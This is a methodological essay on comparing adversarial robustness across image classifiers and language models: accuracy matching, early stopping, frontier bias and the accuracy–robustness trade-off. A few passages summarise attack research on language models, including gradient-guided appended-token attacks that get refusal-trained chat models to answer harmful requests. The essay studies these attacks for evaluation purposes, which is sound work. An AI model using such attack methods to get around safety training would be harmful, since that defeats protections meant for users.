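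If convolutions bias adversarial perturbations toward high frequencies, perturbations against Vision Transformers should have more of their energy at low frequencies, because these networks contain almost no convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained three Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, which reached accuracies of 79.8%, 80.1% and 78.4%. A fully trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, reached 92%. Comparing these networks directly would have confounded architecture with an accuracy gap of about 12 to 14 points, so the team stopped training a ResNet18 when its test accuracy was near 80%.

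They attacked all four networks with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget and averaged the spectra of the perturbations. The perturbations for all three transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet18. Among the transformers, smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations, which also fits the hypothesis.

Even a transformer has one layer that works like a convolution, because its first layer applies the same weights to every patch. The team built a second set of transformers with separate weights for each patch, and the energy moved to still lower frequencies at all three patch sizes. The change also affected accuracy, but not always:

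| Patch width | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| 4 pixels | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| 8 pixels | 78.4% | 74.5% |

At widths 2 and 8, the lower accuracy could have contributed to the shift in frequency. At width 4, the two networks' accuracies differ by only 0.1 points and the shift still appears. This is the best-controlled comparison of the group, since the networks differ in one layer and neither needed early stopping to match the other's accuracy.

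These results show what kind of perturbation fools a network, not how easily it is fooled. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer and for the ResNet18, so its success rate cannot rank them. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that avoiding convolutions does not reduce overall susceptibility to attacks. That is true at this budget, but one network may still need a larger perturbation than another, which would only show up with a smaller budget or by measuring perturbation distance.

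### What else changes when training stops early

The team stopped training the ResNet18 while it was still improving quickly, but took the transformers at their best. The networks therefore differed in their stage of training as well as in architecture. This difference matters because Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that robustness depends on how long training lasts, not only on accuracy and design.

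They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels and tested them after every epoch (one pass through the training images). The error rate on test images kept falling throughout, but the average cross-entropy on those images, the loss used in training, began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs. Vulnerability, which they define as the share of images whose label an attack can change, rose with it. In the last 20 epochs, the networks were sometimes more accurate than in the 20 epochs with the lowest test loss, but they were much more vulnerable. They conclude that stopping training early acts as a defence.

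A network can classify more images correctly while its average loss rises. The cross-entropy loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 images right, with p = 0.8 on those and p = 0.3 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.42. After more training, it gets 82 right with p = 0.99, but p is only 0.01 on the other 18. Accuracy has risen by two points, but the loss has doubled to 0.84 because the network is now very confident in its mistakes.

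A higher loss does not by itself make a network easier to fool. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss without changing any decision. But they measured vulnerability by counting actual label changes, and it rose as well.

The result is limited evidence against early stopping. The attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the 8/255 that RobustBench allows. At the larger budget, an attack would probably overturn nearly every correct answer of an ordinary network, however long it was trained, and the difference would disappear. The effect appeared in networks with little or no adversarial training, so it may be much weaker in well-defended ones.

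The damage also came late in training, with the last few points of accuracy. Stopping a ResNet18 about 12 points short of its final accuracy is a much more drastic intervention and could affect vulnerability differently. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still consider reducing ordinary errors a valid strategy against attacks, because in their formula the gradient of the loss shrinks as the network gives more probability to the correct class.

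Later evidence from language models supports the claim that robustness depends on when training stops, but not the claim that longer training reduces it. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), Howe, Zajac and colleagues took copies of a model saved at different points in the last tenth of its original training and trained each one further on a classification task. The choice of copy and random seed changed robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in model size, and the choice of copy mattered more than the seed. The study does not describe a trend over time.

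Ortega Caro and colleagues found that the ResNet18's perturbations had less low-frequency energy than those of any of the transformers, and early stopping probably narrowed this gap. Networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns before fine ones, and the team reports that perturbations follow the same order during training. Stopping the ResNet18 early should therefore have shifted its perturbations towards low frequencies, closer to those of the transformers. If the team had instead compared attack success at a small budget, the findings of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that early stopping could have made the ResNet18 look more robust than it is when fully trained.

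One check is to save the ResNet18 and the transformers repeatedly during training and compare them at several accuracies. At 60% and 70%, for example, all of them would still be improving. If the difference in their spectra were about the same at 60%, 70% and 80%, the stage of training would be unlikely to explain it. Choosing the saved copies on validation images and attacking the networks on different images keeps chance fluctuations in accuracy from influencing both steps.

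### Designs that leave accuracy almost unchanged

Researchers don't need to stop training early to match accuracy if the design choice under study barely affects it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied one such choice, image size. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks for each size. They gave all the networks the same number of weights and spread out the weights of each convolutional filter so that it covered a similar part of the image at every size. Copying pixels adds no information, and accuracy was about the same at all four sizes.

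Vulnerability was not. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε raises the loss by

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|),

where g₁ to g_d are the gradients of the loss with respect to the d numbers in the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, with the usual random starting weights, each gradient has a typical size proportional to 1/√d. The sum of d such terms grows as √d. An image 256 pixels wide has 64 times as many numbers as one 32 pixels wide, so the same budget should do about eight times as much damage to the loss. The proof covers only untrained networks, but in the trained ones the sum also grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Differences in accuracy cannot explain this because there were almost none.

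The study's second example compares three ways for convolutional networks to shrink their internal grids in stages: replacing each block of four numbers with its average, replacing it with its maximum, or moving the convolutional window two steps at a time. The team trained 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies were all very close, but the networks that took averages were more robust than the other two types. With 20 networks per type, an unusual training run is also unlikely to explain the difference.

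Some face classifiers likewise keep nearly the same accuracy when their kernel size changes. Such cases are convenient, but the conclusions apply only to the range of designs in which accuracy stays flat. If a researcher tries ten designs and keeps only the four that are equally accurate, the findings don't cover the other six.

The result of a comparison at matched accuracy can depend on which accuracy is chosen. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also varied the strength of adversarial training at each image size and plotted accuracy against vulnerability. With weak adversarial training, networks for large images were more vulnerable than equally accurate networks for small ones. With strong adversarial training, accuracy fell and the curves for the four sizes overlapped, so image size no longer made a difference to vulnerability at a given accuracy.

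### Tasks on which every model does well

On an easy enough task, even models of very different ability have similar accuracy. Howe, Zajac and colleagues used this to study whether larger language models are harder to attack. They took the ten models of the Pythia family, which range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights in the form used here. The developers of Pythia had trained all ten on the same text by the same procedure, so that size was the main difference. The team then trained each model further, with three seeds, on each of four tasks with two possible answers:

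| Task | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: is an email spam? | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| PasswordMatch: are two strings equal? | 100% | 100% |
| WordLength: which of two words is longer? | 83.6% | 97.6% |

Model accuracies match closely on two tasks and poorly on the other two. Even on Spam, one model in the middle of the range is listed at 90%. PasswordMatch is the ideal case because when every model gets every example right, each model's correct set, the common correct set and the full test set are identical, so filtering cannot affect the comparison.

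The main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text and repeatedly replaces them, guided by gradients, to make the model give the wrong answer. Howe and colleagues measured its success rate on examples each model had classified correctly. Larger models tended to resist it better, but the effect was weak and noisy, and robustness did not improve steadily with size. They found similarly large variation on all four tasks.

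In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a longer, later version of the work, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) added a second model family, more tasks and another attack. They again used at least three seeds for the classification tasks, and they adjusted the attack strength for each task so that the success rate would not be stuck at 0% or 100%. They conclude that size alone does not guarantee robustness. The Pythia results differ sharply between tasks. The accuracies below are the lowest across seeds.

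| Task | Accuracy, smallest model | Accuracy, largest model | Attack success as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion weights than at 124 million |
| IMDB | 86.1% | 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to below 20% |
| WordLength | 87.6% | 96.0% | No apparent gain in robustness |

Accuracy rises by about nine points on IMDB and eight on WordLength, but robustness improves only on IMDB, so higher accuracy does not always bring higher robustness.

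The fall in attack success rate on IMDB is also far too large to come from scoring the models on different reviews. Given their accuracies, the smallest and largest models must both be right on at least 81.6% of the reviews. The attack overturns less than 20% of the largest model's correct answers, or at most 19.1% of all reviews. Even if all of these were among the reviews that both models get right, the attack's success rate on those shared reviews would be at most 23.4%, against almost 100% for the smallest model. But this does not show whether size made the model robust directly or by making it more accurate.

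When models score near the ceiling on a task, similar accuracies can hide large differences between them. A model with 98% accuracy makes twice as many errors as one with 99%. The two models may also get the easy examples right by very different margins, which accuracy does not measure.

Matching models at an accuracy far below the ceiling is worse. On a task called Helpful, which asks in which of two conversations an AI assistant was more helpful, the smallest and largest Pythia models both scored 60.9%, where random guessing would score 50%. If each model could reliably answer some questions and guessed on the rest, it would reliably answer 21.8% and get another 39.1% right by chance. Almost two thirds of its correct answers would then be luck, and an attack that overturned those would reveal little about robustness.

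The later version also includes a task without matched accuracy. Howe and colleagues gave harmful requests to about five sizes of a chat model that its developers had trained to refuse them, and counted an attack as successful if the model answered a request it had previously refused. Larger models were more robust at every step. But the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the requests before any attack, compared with 98.1% for the largest, so the largest was scored on many requests that the smallest had already answered. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to the safety training, and they consider the classification tasks the fairer way to compare models across such a range of sizes.

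After five rounds of adversarial training in these experiments, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, while accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Because accuracy usually didn't fall, this before-and-after comparison is easier to interpret than the same comparison for image classifiers, which normally lose accuracy in adversarial training, as Bunzel's comparisons showed.

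### Equal accuracy on different images

Two networks with the same accuracy can get different images right. Models C and D, from the example with cats and cars, both had 60% clean accuracy, but their survival rates differed by ten points because D's correct set contained fewer cats.

Two networks with the same accuracy can classify different images correctly, but these differences are more limited when accuracy is high. If both networks have accuracy a, and a is above one half, the fraction of test images that both classify correctly is at least 2a − 1 and at most a.

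| Accuracy of both networks | Smallest common correct set | Largest common correct set |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 22% of test images | 61% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

At 99% accuracy, the two networks are almost certain to be scored on nearly the same images. At 80%, where Ortega Caro and colleagues matched their networks, up to a quarter of one network's correct answers could be on images that the other gets wrong. Below 50%, the networks may have no correct answers in common. Matching accuracy therefore cannot replace using a common correct set, and applying both controls excludes only a few images when accuracy is high.

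### Total effect and effect at equal accuracy

The main objection to accuracy matching is that accuracy can be a mediator. If a design affects robustness partly by changing accuracy, matching leaves that part out. In the simplest case, where the two contributions add up,

total effect = effect at equal accuracy + effect of the change in accuracy.

Suppose a new design raises clean accuracy from 80% to 92%, and a researcher matches the old design's 80% in two ways, once by stopping the new design's training early and once by training it to the end on fewer images.

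| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 80% | 50% | 40.0% |
| New design, fully trained | 92% | 55% | 41.4% |
| New design, stopped early | 80% | 45% | 44.0% |
| New design, fewer training images | 80% | 53% | 37.6% |

The new design raises attack success by 5 points in total. When accuracy is matched by early stopping, the design appears to lower attack success by 5 points and the extra accuracy appears to add 10. When accuracy is matched by training on fewer images, the design appears to raise attack success by 3 points and the extra accuracy appears to add 2. The design's estimated effect changes sign between the two methods, even though both versions have 80% accuracy.

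A researcher can lower a model's accuracy only by changing something else, such as training time, the amount of data or the strength of a penalty, and each of these may affect robustness in its own way. A result "at equal accuracy" is therefore incomplete unless the paper states how it matched accuracy. If two unrelated matching methods give similar results, the networks' accuracy is a more plausible explanation than a side effect of either method.

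Picking equally accurate models from a public collection does not avoid the problem. Suppose larger networks are usually more accurate, and a researcher finds a large network that is only as accurate as a small one. Something must have offset the advantage of its size, perhaps a poor training recipe or less data, and that may have affected its robustness too. Montgomery and colleagues describe this bias, which comes from selecting on a post-treatment variable, in this case accuracy.

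The match also does not have to be perfect, and how close it must be depends on how fast robustness changes with accuracy. In the early stopping example, a 12-point difference in accuracy accompanies a 10-point difference in attack success. The accuracies of the three standard transformers span 1.7 points, and at that rate a mismatch of this size would shift attack success by about 1.4 points. That shift is negligible if the models' attack success differs by 20 points, but not if it differs by 2.

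Someone choosing a design needs the total effect, because they will train the chosen network as well as they can and get its accuracy along with its robustness. The convention that Yadav and colleagues follow works for this purpose if the search for good settings is equally thorough for every model. The total effect also matters for predicting whether larger language models will be harder to attack, since those models will usually be more accurate too.

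To isolate how a design affects robustness, a researcher needs to compare networks at equal accuracy. Ortega Caro and colleagues asked whether convolutions themselves lead to high-frequency perturbations, and a ResNet18 with 92% accuracy could have differed from the transformers simply because it had learned more. If a design leaves accuracy unchanged, as image size did for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, one experiment can usually show its effect both at equal accuracy and after full training. Otherwise, the researcher can report the fully trained and matched networks side by side, which takes little extra training if the matched network is a saved copy from the same run.

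## When accuracy is itself the variable under study

Some studies test whether more accurate models are less robust, so clean accuracy is the variable under study instead of something to hold fixed. A researcher can set a kernel size of 3 or 7 pixels directly, but can change accuracy only indirectly, in ways that also affect robustness. These side effects complicate accuracy matching too.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes Hernán and Taubman's argument that lowering body mass index may affect mortality differently depending on whether people exercise or have liposuction, so the effect of obesity is undefined until someone specifies the intervention. The paper objects that, on this view, epidemiologists could no longer treat obesity or high blood pressure as causes. Researchers who study classifiers can at least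 raise accuracy in several ways and check whether robustness changes in the same direction each time.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In 2018, Su and colleagues concluded that robustness suffers when designers pursue accuracy alone. They compared 18 ImageNet networks in seven families, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), on the same 1,000 random validation images, excluding for each network the images it misclassified.

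Their main attacks were targeted, meaning that each aimed for one particular wrong label, drawn at random for each image. They searched for the smallest change that produced this label, using I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, for the ℓ∞ norm and the Carlini–Wagner attack for the ℓ2 norm. They divided the ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels because the networks take images of different sizes. Both attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images for every network. For 100 of the images, they also computed CLEVER scores, which estimate a lower bound on the size of the smallest such change without running an attack.

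Su and colleagues then fitted a curve to six of the networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These form the accuracy–robustness frontier, meaning that no other network in the set is both more accurate and more robust than any of them. The curve has the form

distance = a + b · ln(1 − accuracy).

| Measure | a | b | Fall when the error rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
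| ℓ∞ distance | 6.2 × 10⁻² | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻² |
| ℓ2 distance per pixel | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.76 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CLEVER score | 12.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Halving the error rate lowers its logarithm by ln 2, or 0.693, so the distance falls by 0.693b from any starting point. For the ℓ∞ norm, the distance falls by 0.020, or about five steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Su and colleagues put this reduction at roughly 60% of AlexNet's distance, but the formula gives 53%, since AlexNet's accuracy of 56.9% corresponds to a distance of 0.038. For NASNet, which has an accuracy of 82.7%, the formula gives a distance of 0.011.

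The formula can't hold much beyond these networks, because it gives an ℓ∞ distance of zero at an accuracy of about 88% and a negative distance at 91.0%, the accuracy of the best ordinary ImageNet model that Bunzel lists. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, also warn that not every equation is a causal model. This one describes six networks, and a designer can't use it to predict what will happen to a given network if its error rate is halved.

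### The check on 327 shared images

Testing each network on the images it classifies correctly can make accurate networks look less robust, so the results on the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly are an important check. Su and colleagues describe the trends on these images as consistent with the main results, but their printed formulas are less consistent than that suggests. The table also includes their formulas for a harder attack, which targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

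| Norm | Own correct sets, random target | 327 shared images, random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (× 10⁻²) | 6.2 + 2.9 ln(error) | 8.5 + 4.3 ln(error) | 8.5 + 4.3 ln(error) |
| ℓ2 (× 10⁻⁵) | 2.1 + 1.1 ln(error) | 1.73 + 0.90 ln(error) | 2.7 + 1.5 ln(error) |

On the shared images, the slope rises by about 50% for the ℓ∞ norm but falls by 18% for the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ formula is also identical to the one under the figure for the least likely target, so one caption may be a copy of the other.

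The ℓ2 formulas suggest which one is wrong. They put AlexNet's distance at 1.17 on its own correct set, 0.97 on the shared images and 1.44 for the least likely target, which is the harder attack. The repeated ℓ∞ formula raises AlexNet's distance from 3.8 to 4.9. Since the ℓ2 distance rises for the least likely target but falls on the shared images, the repeated formula probably belongs to the least likely target. The ℓ∞ slope for the shared images is best treated as unknown.

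The ℓ2 result does support Su and colleagues. Both of its coefficients shrink by about 18%, so the distance falls with accuracy in the same proportion as before, and the choice of images does not explain the trend in that norm. The smaller distances are still odd, because images that every network classifies correctly should be harder to attack.

### What else differs along the frontier

AlexNet strongly influences the fitted line because it is far less accurate than the other five frontier networks, which range from 71.1% to 82.7%. It also has the largest kernels, 11 and 5 pixels wide in its first two layers, while every convolutional layer in the VGG networks uses a width of 3. AlexNet has only eight layers, against 16 or more in the VGG networks, and takes smaller images than NASNet (227 pixels wide against 331). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that equally accurate networks were easier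 to fool when they took larger images. By their square-root rule, this difference in image size would reduce the ℓ∞ distance by a factor of about 1.5. Under the formula, it falls by a factor of 3.4 from AlexNet to NASNet. Image size could therefore explain some of the decline, and kernel size or depth could explain more.

Accuracy alone does not determine robustness. Su and colleagues report that MobileNet-0.50, with an accuracy of 59.1%, is more vulnerable than AlexNet on every measure and one of the most vulnerable networks in the study, although the formula gives it an ℓ∞ distance only 4% shorter than AlexNet's. AlexNet is also more robust than the smallest MobileNet, which has the lowest accuracy of the 18 networks (41.5%) and should be the most robust by the formula. AlexNet is the most robust of the 18.

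The trend also reverses within families. Deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks were slightly more robust in the ℓ∞ norm, and most were also more accurate. The three ResNets, for example, have accuracies of 75.6%, 77.0% and 77.8% from shallowest to deepest. This comparison is better controlled because networks in one family differ in fewer other ways than AlexNet and NASNet do, but the effect is small.

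Fitting only the frontier creates a further problem, because it selects networks by their robustness, which is the outcome. If one frontier network is more accurate than another, it must be less robust, or the other would not be on the frontier. The fitted line will therefore slope downwards whatever the relation among all the networks. Here is an invented example:

| Network | Accuracy | Perturbation distance | On the frontier |
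|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | no |
| 2 | 65% | 3 | no |
| 3 | 70% | 5 | no |
| 4 | 75% | 8 | yes |
| 5 | 80% | 7 | yes |
| 6 | 85% | 6 | yes |

A straight line through all six networks rises by 0.23 for each point of accuracy, while a line through the three on the frontier falls by 0.20. Even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated, a set of 18 networks would have 3.5 on its frontier on average, and robustness would fall as accuracy rose among them. The frontier still shows designers which combinations of accuracy and robustness others have achieved. But to make a claim about the effect of accuracy, researchers need to use all 18 networks and account for their other differences.

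### Evidence that points the other way

Two years before Su and colleagues' study, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) reached the opposite conclusion, using some of the same networks. It compared eight networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and three ResNets, with error rates from 43.2% down to 25.1%. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Rozsa and colleagues chose ten images that all eight networks classified correctly, so the test set was balanced and the same for every network. Fooling the more accurate networks generally took larger changes to the image. For example, changing the pixel values in a photograph of a tiger shark by at most 1 step out of 255 fooled VGG-16, but fooling ResNet-152 took changes of up to 9.

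Both studies tested the networks on shared images, so unequal image sets can't explain this disagreement. The attacks are a more likely cause. Rozsa and colleagues computed one direction for each image and moved along it until the label changed, which can miss much smaller changes in other directions. They also accepted any wrong label and used training images, which the more accurate networks may have fitted by wider margins.

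Accuracy and robustness also rise together among adversarially trained networks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained 12 such networks on ImageNet and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255. The correlation between clean and robust accuracy across the 12 networks is 0.99. The attack success rate also falls, from 49% for ResNet-50 (67.0% clean accuracy) to 22% for the large Swin transformer (79.7%), so robust accuracy is not rising only because the networks classify more clean images correctly. However, the networks differ in size and architecture, and a better architecture could improve both accuracy and robustness, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

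Liu and colleagues found no uniform relationship between accuracy and robustness among ordinary networks. Some of the more accurate ones lost accuracy faster as the attack budget grew. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset raised the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B from 75.8% to 84.6% and that of Swin-B from 83.4% to 85.1%. This pretraining made the ViT networks more robust but the Swin networks less robust.

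Changes to the training images have similarly mixed effects. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares ways of altering training images, using a definition of robustness that covers ordinary image corruption as well as attacks. It found all four combinations of higher or lower accuracy with higher or lower robustness. On ImageNet, the PixMix method lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, the StyleAug method raised accuracy by 0.3 points but reduced robustness. In the mathematical model of *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, adding hard examples to adversarial training makes the classifier more accurate on hard test examples but less accurate on them under attack.

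The effect of higher accuracy on robustness depends on what raised the accuracy, much as Hernán and Taubman argue that the effect of body weight on mortality depends on what changed the weight.

### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

Researchers also debate whether a classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some data it cannot. Their data have two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each have a mean of η times the label, but are so noisy that any one of them is nearly useless alone.

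Averaging the weak features removes most of the noise. With 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, the average for class +1 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03, which makes the sign almost always wrong. The same attack cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which has a magnitude of 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

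The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the data's distribution.

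Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that standard image datasets are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of a different class, and the smallest was 0.212. The usual attack budget of 0.031 is less than half that distance. They also prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r.

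Building that classifier would require every possible image of every class, so the proof shows that it exists but not how to train it. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to current training methods, which produce robust networks that do much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust test accuracy.

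The two results are compatible because one concerns an invented distribution and the other concerns the distances between real images. Tsipras and colleagues also allow that a perfect classifier may exist for a real dataset while trained networks still rely on fragile features. The trade-off remains a problem in practice, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it hard to handle. Neither proof settles whether ordinary networks become easier to fool as designers make them more accurate, which is the question Su and colleagues asked.

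### Scores meant to remove accuracy

Some researchers try to control for accuracy by adjusting the robustness score for it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the width of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, by multiplying the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Wider networks were always more accurate on unaltered images. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images. By this ratio, ordinary networks were most robust at an intermediate width, while adversarially trained ones generally became more robust as width increased.

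The table shows the ratio for three networks of normal width, attacked with a single gradient step and a budget of 16/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.38 |
| Adversarial, against a step towards the least likely label | 77.6% | 73.9% | 0.95 |
| Adversarial, against a step away from the true label | 76.6% | 87.0% | 1.14 |

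A ratio above 1 means that the attack raised the network's accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which the attack uses the true label to compute the change and the network learns during training to infer the label from that change. A high ratio can also reflect a weak attack. When they replaced the single step towards the least likely label with many small steps, a network trained like the one in the second row kept only 1.5% accuracy, a ratio of 0.02.

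Even when the attack works properly, the ratio does not make models comparable. If the attack never accidentally corrects an error, the ratio equals the survival rate on the model's own correct set, so it has the same bias. In the earlier example with easy and hard images, it would wrongly favour model B, by 0.53 to 0.43.

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, propose a score that needs no fixed budget and that they describe as independent of accuracy. They observed that accuracy usually falls exponentially as the allowed distortion D grows:

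accuracy(D) = accuracy(0) · e^(−λD).

The half-distortion is the distortion D at which accuracy falls to half its starting value. Setting e^(−λD) to ½ gives D = ln 2/λ. They measure distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value on a 0–255 scale, and test every model on 1,000 ImageNet images. A white-box attack can use the network's gradients, while their black-box attack uses only the network's output label.

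| Model | Clean accuracy | Half-distortion, white-box | Half-distortion, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.8% | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| VGG-16 | 74.9% | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| ResNet-50, torchvision version | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| ResNet-50, timm version | 80.5% | 0.15 | 4.35 |
| EfficientNet | 82.8% | 0.17 | 3.56 |
| EfficientNet, AdvProp training | 84.3% | 0.31 | 4.35 |
| SEResNeXt-50 | 85.9% | 0.12 | 5.01 |
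| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 |

AlexNet again does well for an older network against the white-box attack, with about twice the half-distortion of VGG-16. But its black-box half-distortion is the lowest of all 16 models in the benchmark, so the least accurate network can look robust or fragile depending on the attack.

The two ordinary ResNet-50s, one from timm and one from torchvision (both public collections of trained networks), have the same architecture but differ in training. The timm version is more accurate and harder to fool with either attack. AdvProp, which uses attacked images to improve ordinary accuracy, also raised both accuracy and robustness. Full adversarial training multiplied the white-box half-distortion by at least 17 but lowered accuracy by at least 17 points.

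Half-distortion, the distortion that overturns half of a model's correct answers, is the median perturbation distance on the model's own correct set, so it still depends on which images the model gets right. Suppose that, for both models in the earlier example, accuracy halves at a distortion of 2 on the easy images and 0.5 on the hard images. Model A's half-distortion is then 1.21 and model B's is 1.64, but on the common correct set both are 1.64.

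### The accuracy cost of robust training

Researchers can also study the trade-off in the other direction, by measuring how much clean accuracy a model loses when its developers train it to resist attacks. Here they can choose the training method directly. Bunzel's benchmark, VanillaBench (July 2026), compares the clean accuracy of ordinary models with that of all 186 robust models then listed in four RobustBench categories. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for several choices of ordinary model. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

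| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Best as of the same year | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −29.4 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

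Matching by year, which is meant to account for general progress in image classification, changes almost nothing. The best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 99.5%, dates from 2020, so most robust models are compared with the same reference with or without matching. Both comparisons also compare an average robust model with the single best ordinary one. On ImageNet, the median ordinary model is 8.4 points below the best, which accounts for almost half of the 17.9-point gap.

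The architecture-matched gaps are better estimates of how much robust training lowers accuracy, but 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture instead of the same one. The last column excludes these, which leaves only ten CIFAR-100 models and nine in the ℓ2 category. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ categories had additional training data, which probably makes the drop look smaller. The ordinary accuracies come from published figures, and those for many ImageNet networks reflect older training recipes. The recipe alone can shift accuracy by 2.6 points, as it does between the two ResNet-50s in ROBIC.

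The networks of Liu and colleagues provide a check on the ImageNet figure. For 11 architectures, they list both an ordinary version and one they adversarially trained themselves. The robust versions were 6.8 points less accurate on average, a somewhat smaller loss than Bunzel's 8.5. The losses ranged from 2.4 points for ViT-B to 11.4 for Wide-ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues downloaded most of the ordinary versions, so training recipes differ here as well.

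Robust models generally have lower clean accuracy than standard models, but the most robust of them are not necessarily the least accurate. The ten most robust ImageNet models in VanillaBench average 77.9% clean accuracy, against 73.1% for all 30.

The accuracy lost to adversarial training also depends on how large an attack the model is trained to withstand. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for four architectures trained by the same procedure on 100 ImageNet classes, with attack sizes from 0 (ordinary training) to 3.

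| Architecture | Clean accuracy at training budget 0 | At 0.25 | At 3 | Robust accuracy at attack budget 0.25, after training at 0 | After training at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 79.3% | 69.9% | 45.9% | 73.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 74.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 83.2% | 76.3% | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 80.0% | 66.5% | 41.4% | 74.6% |

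With the smallest nonzero budget, clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points in three of the four architectures, while robust accuracy rose by 21 to 28 points. In the fourth, VGG-16, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and robust accuracy rose by 33. With a budget of 3, clean accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points.

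## Attacks that work better on one model than on another

Robust accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model:

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images on which the attack missed a perturbation.

Suppose two models both have a true robust accuracy of 40%, but the attack fails to find an existing adversarial perturbation on 2% of images for one and 12% for the other. The second model then looks 10 points more robust. Using identical attack settings doesn't prevent this, because the same loss and step size can suit one model and not the other. The gap would remain even if both models correctly classified the same images, with equal numbers from every class.

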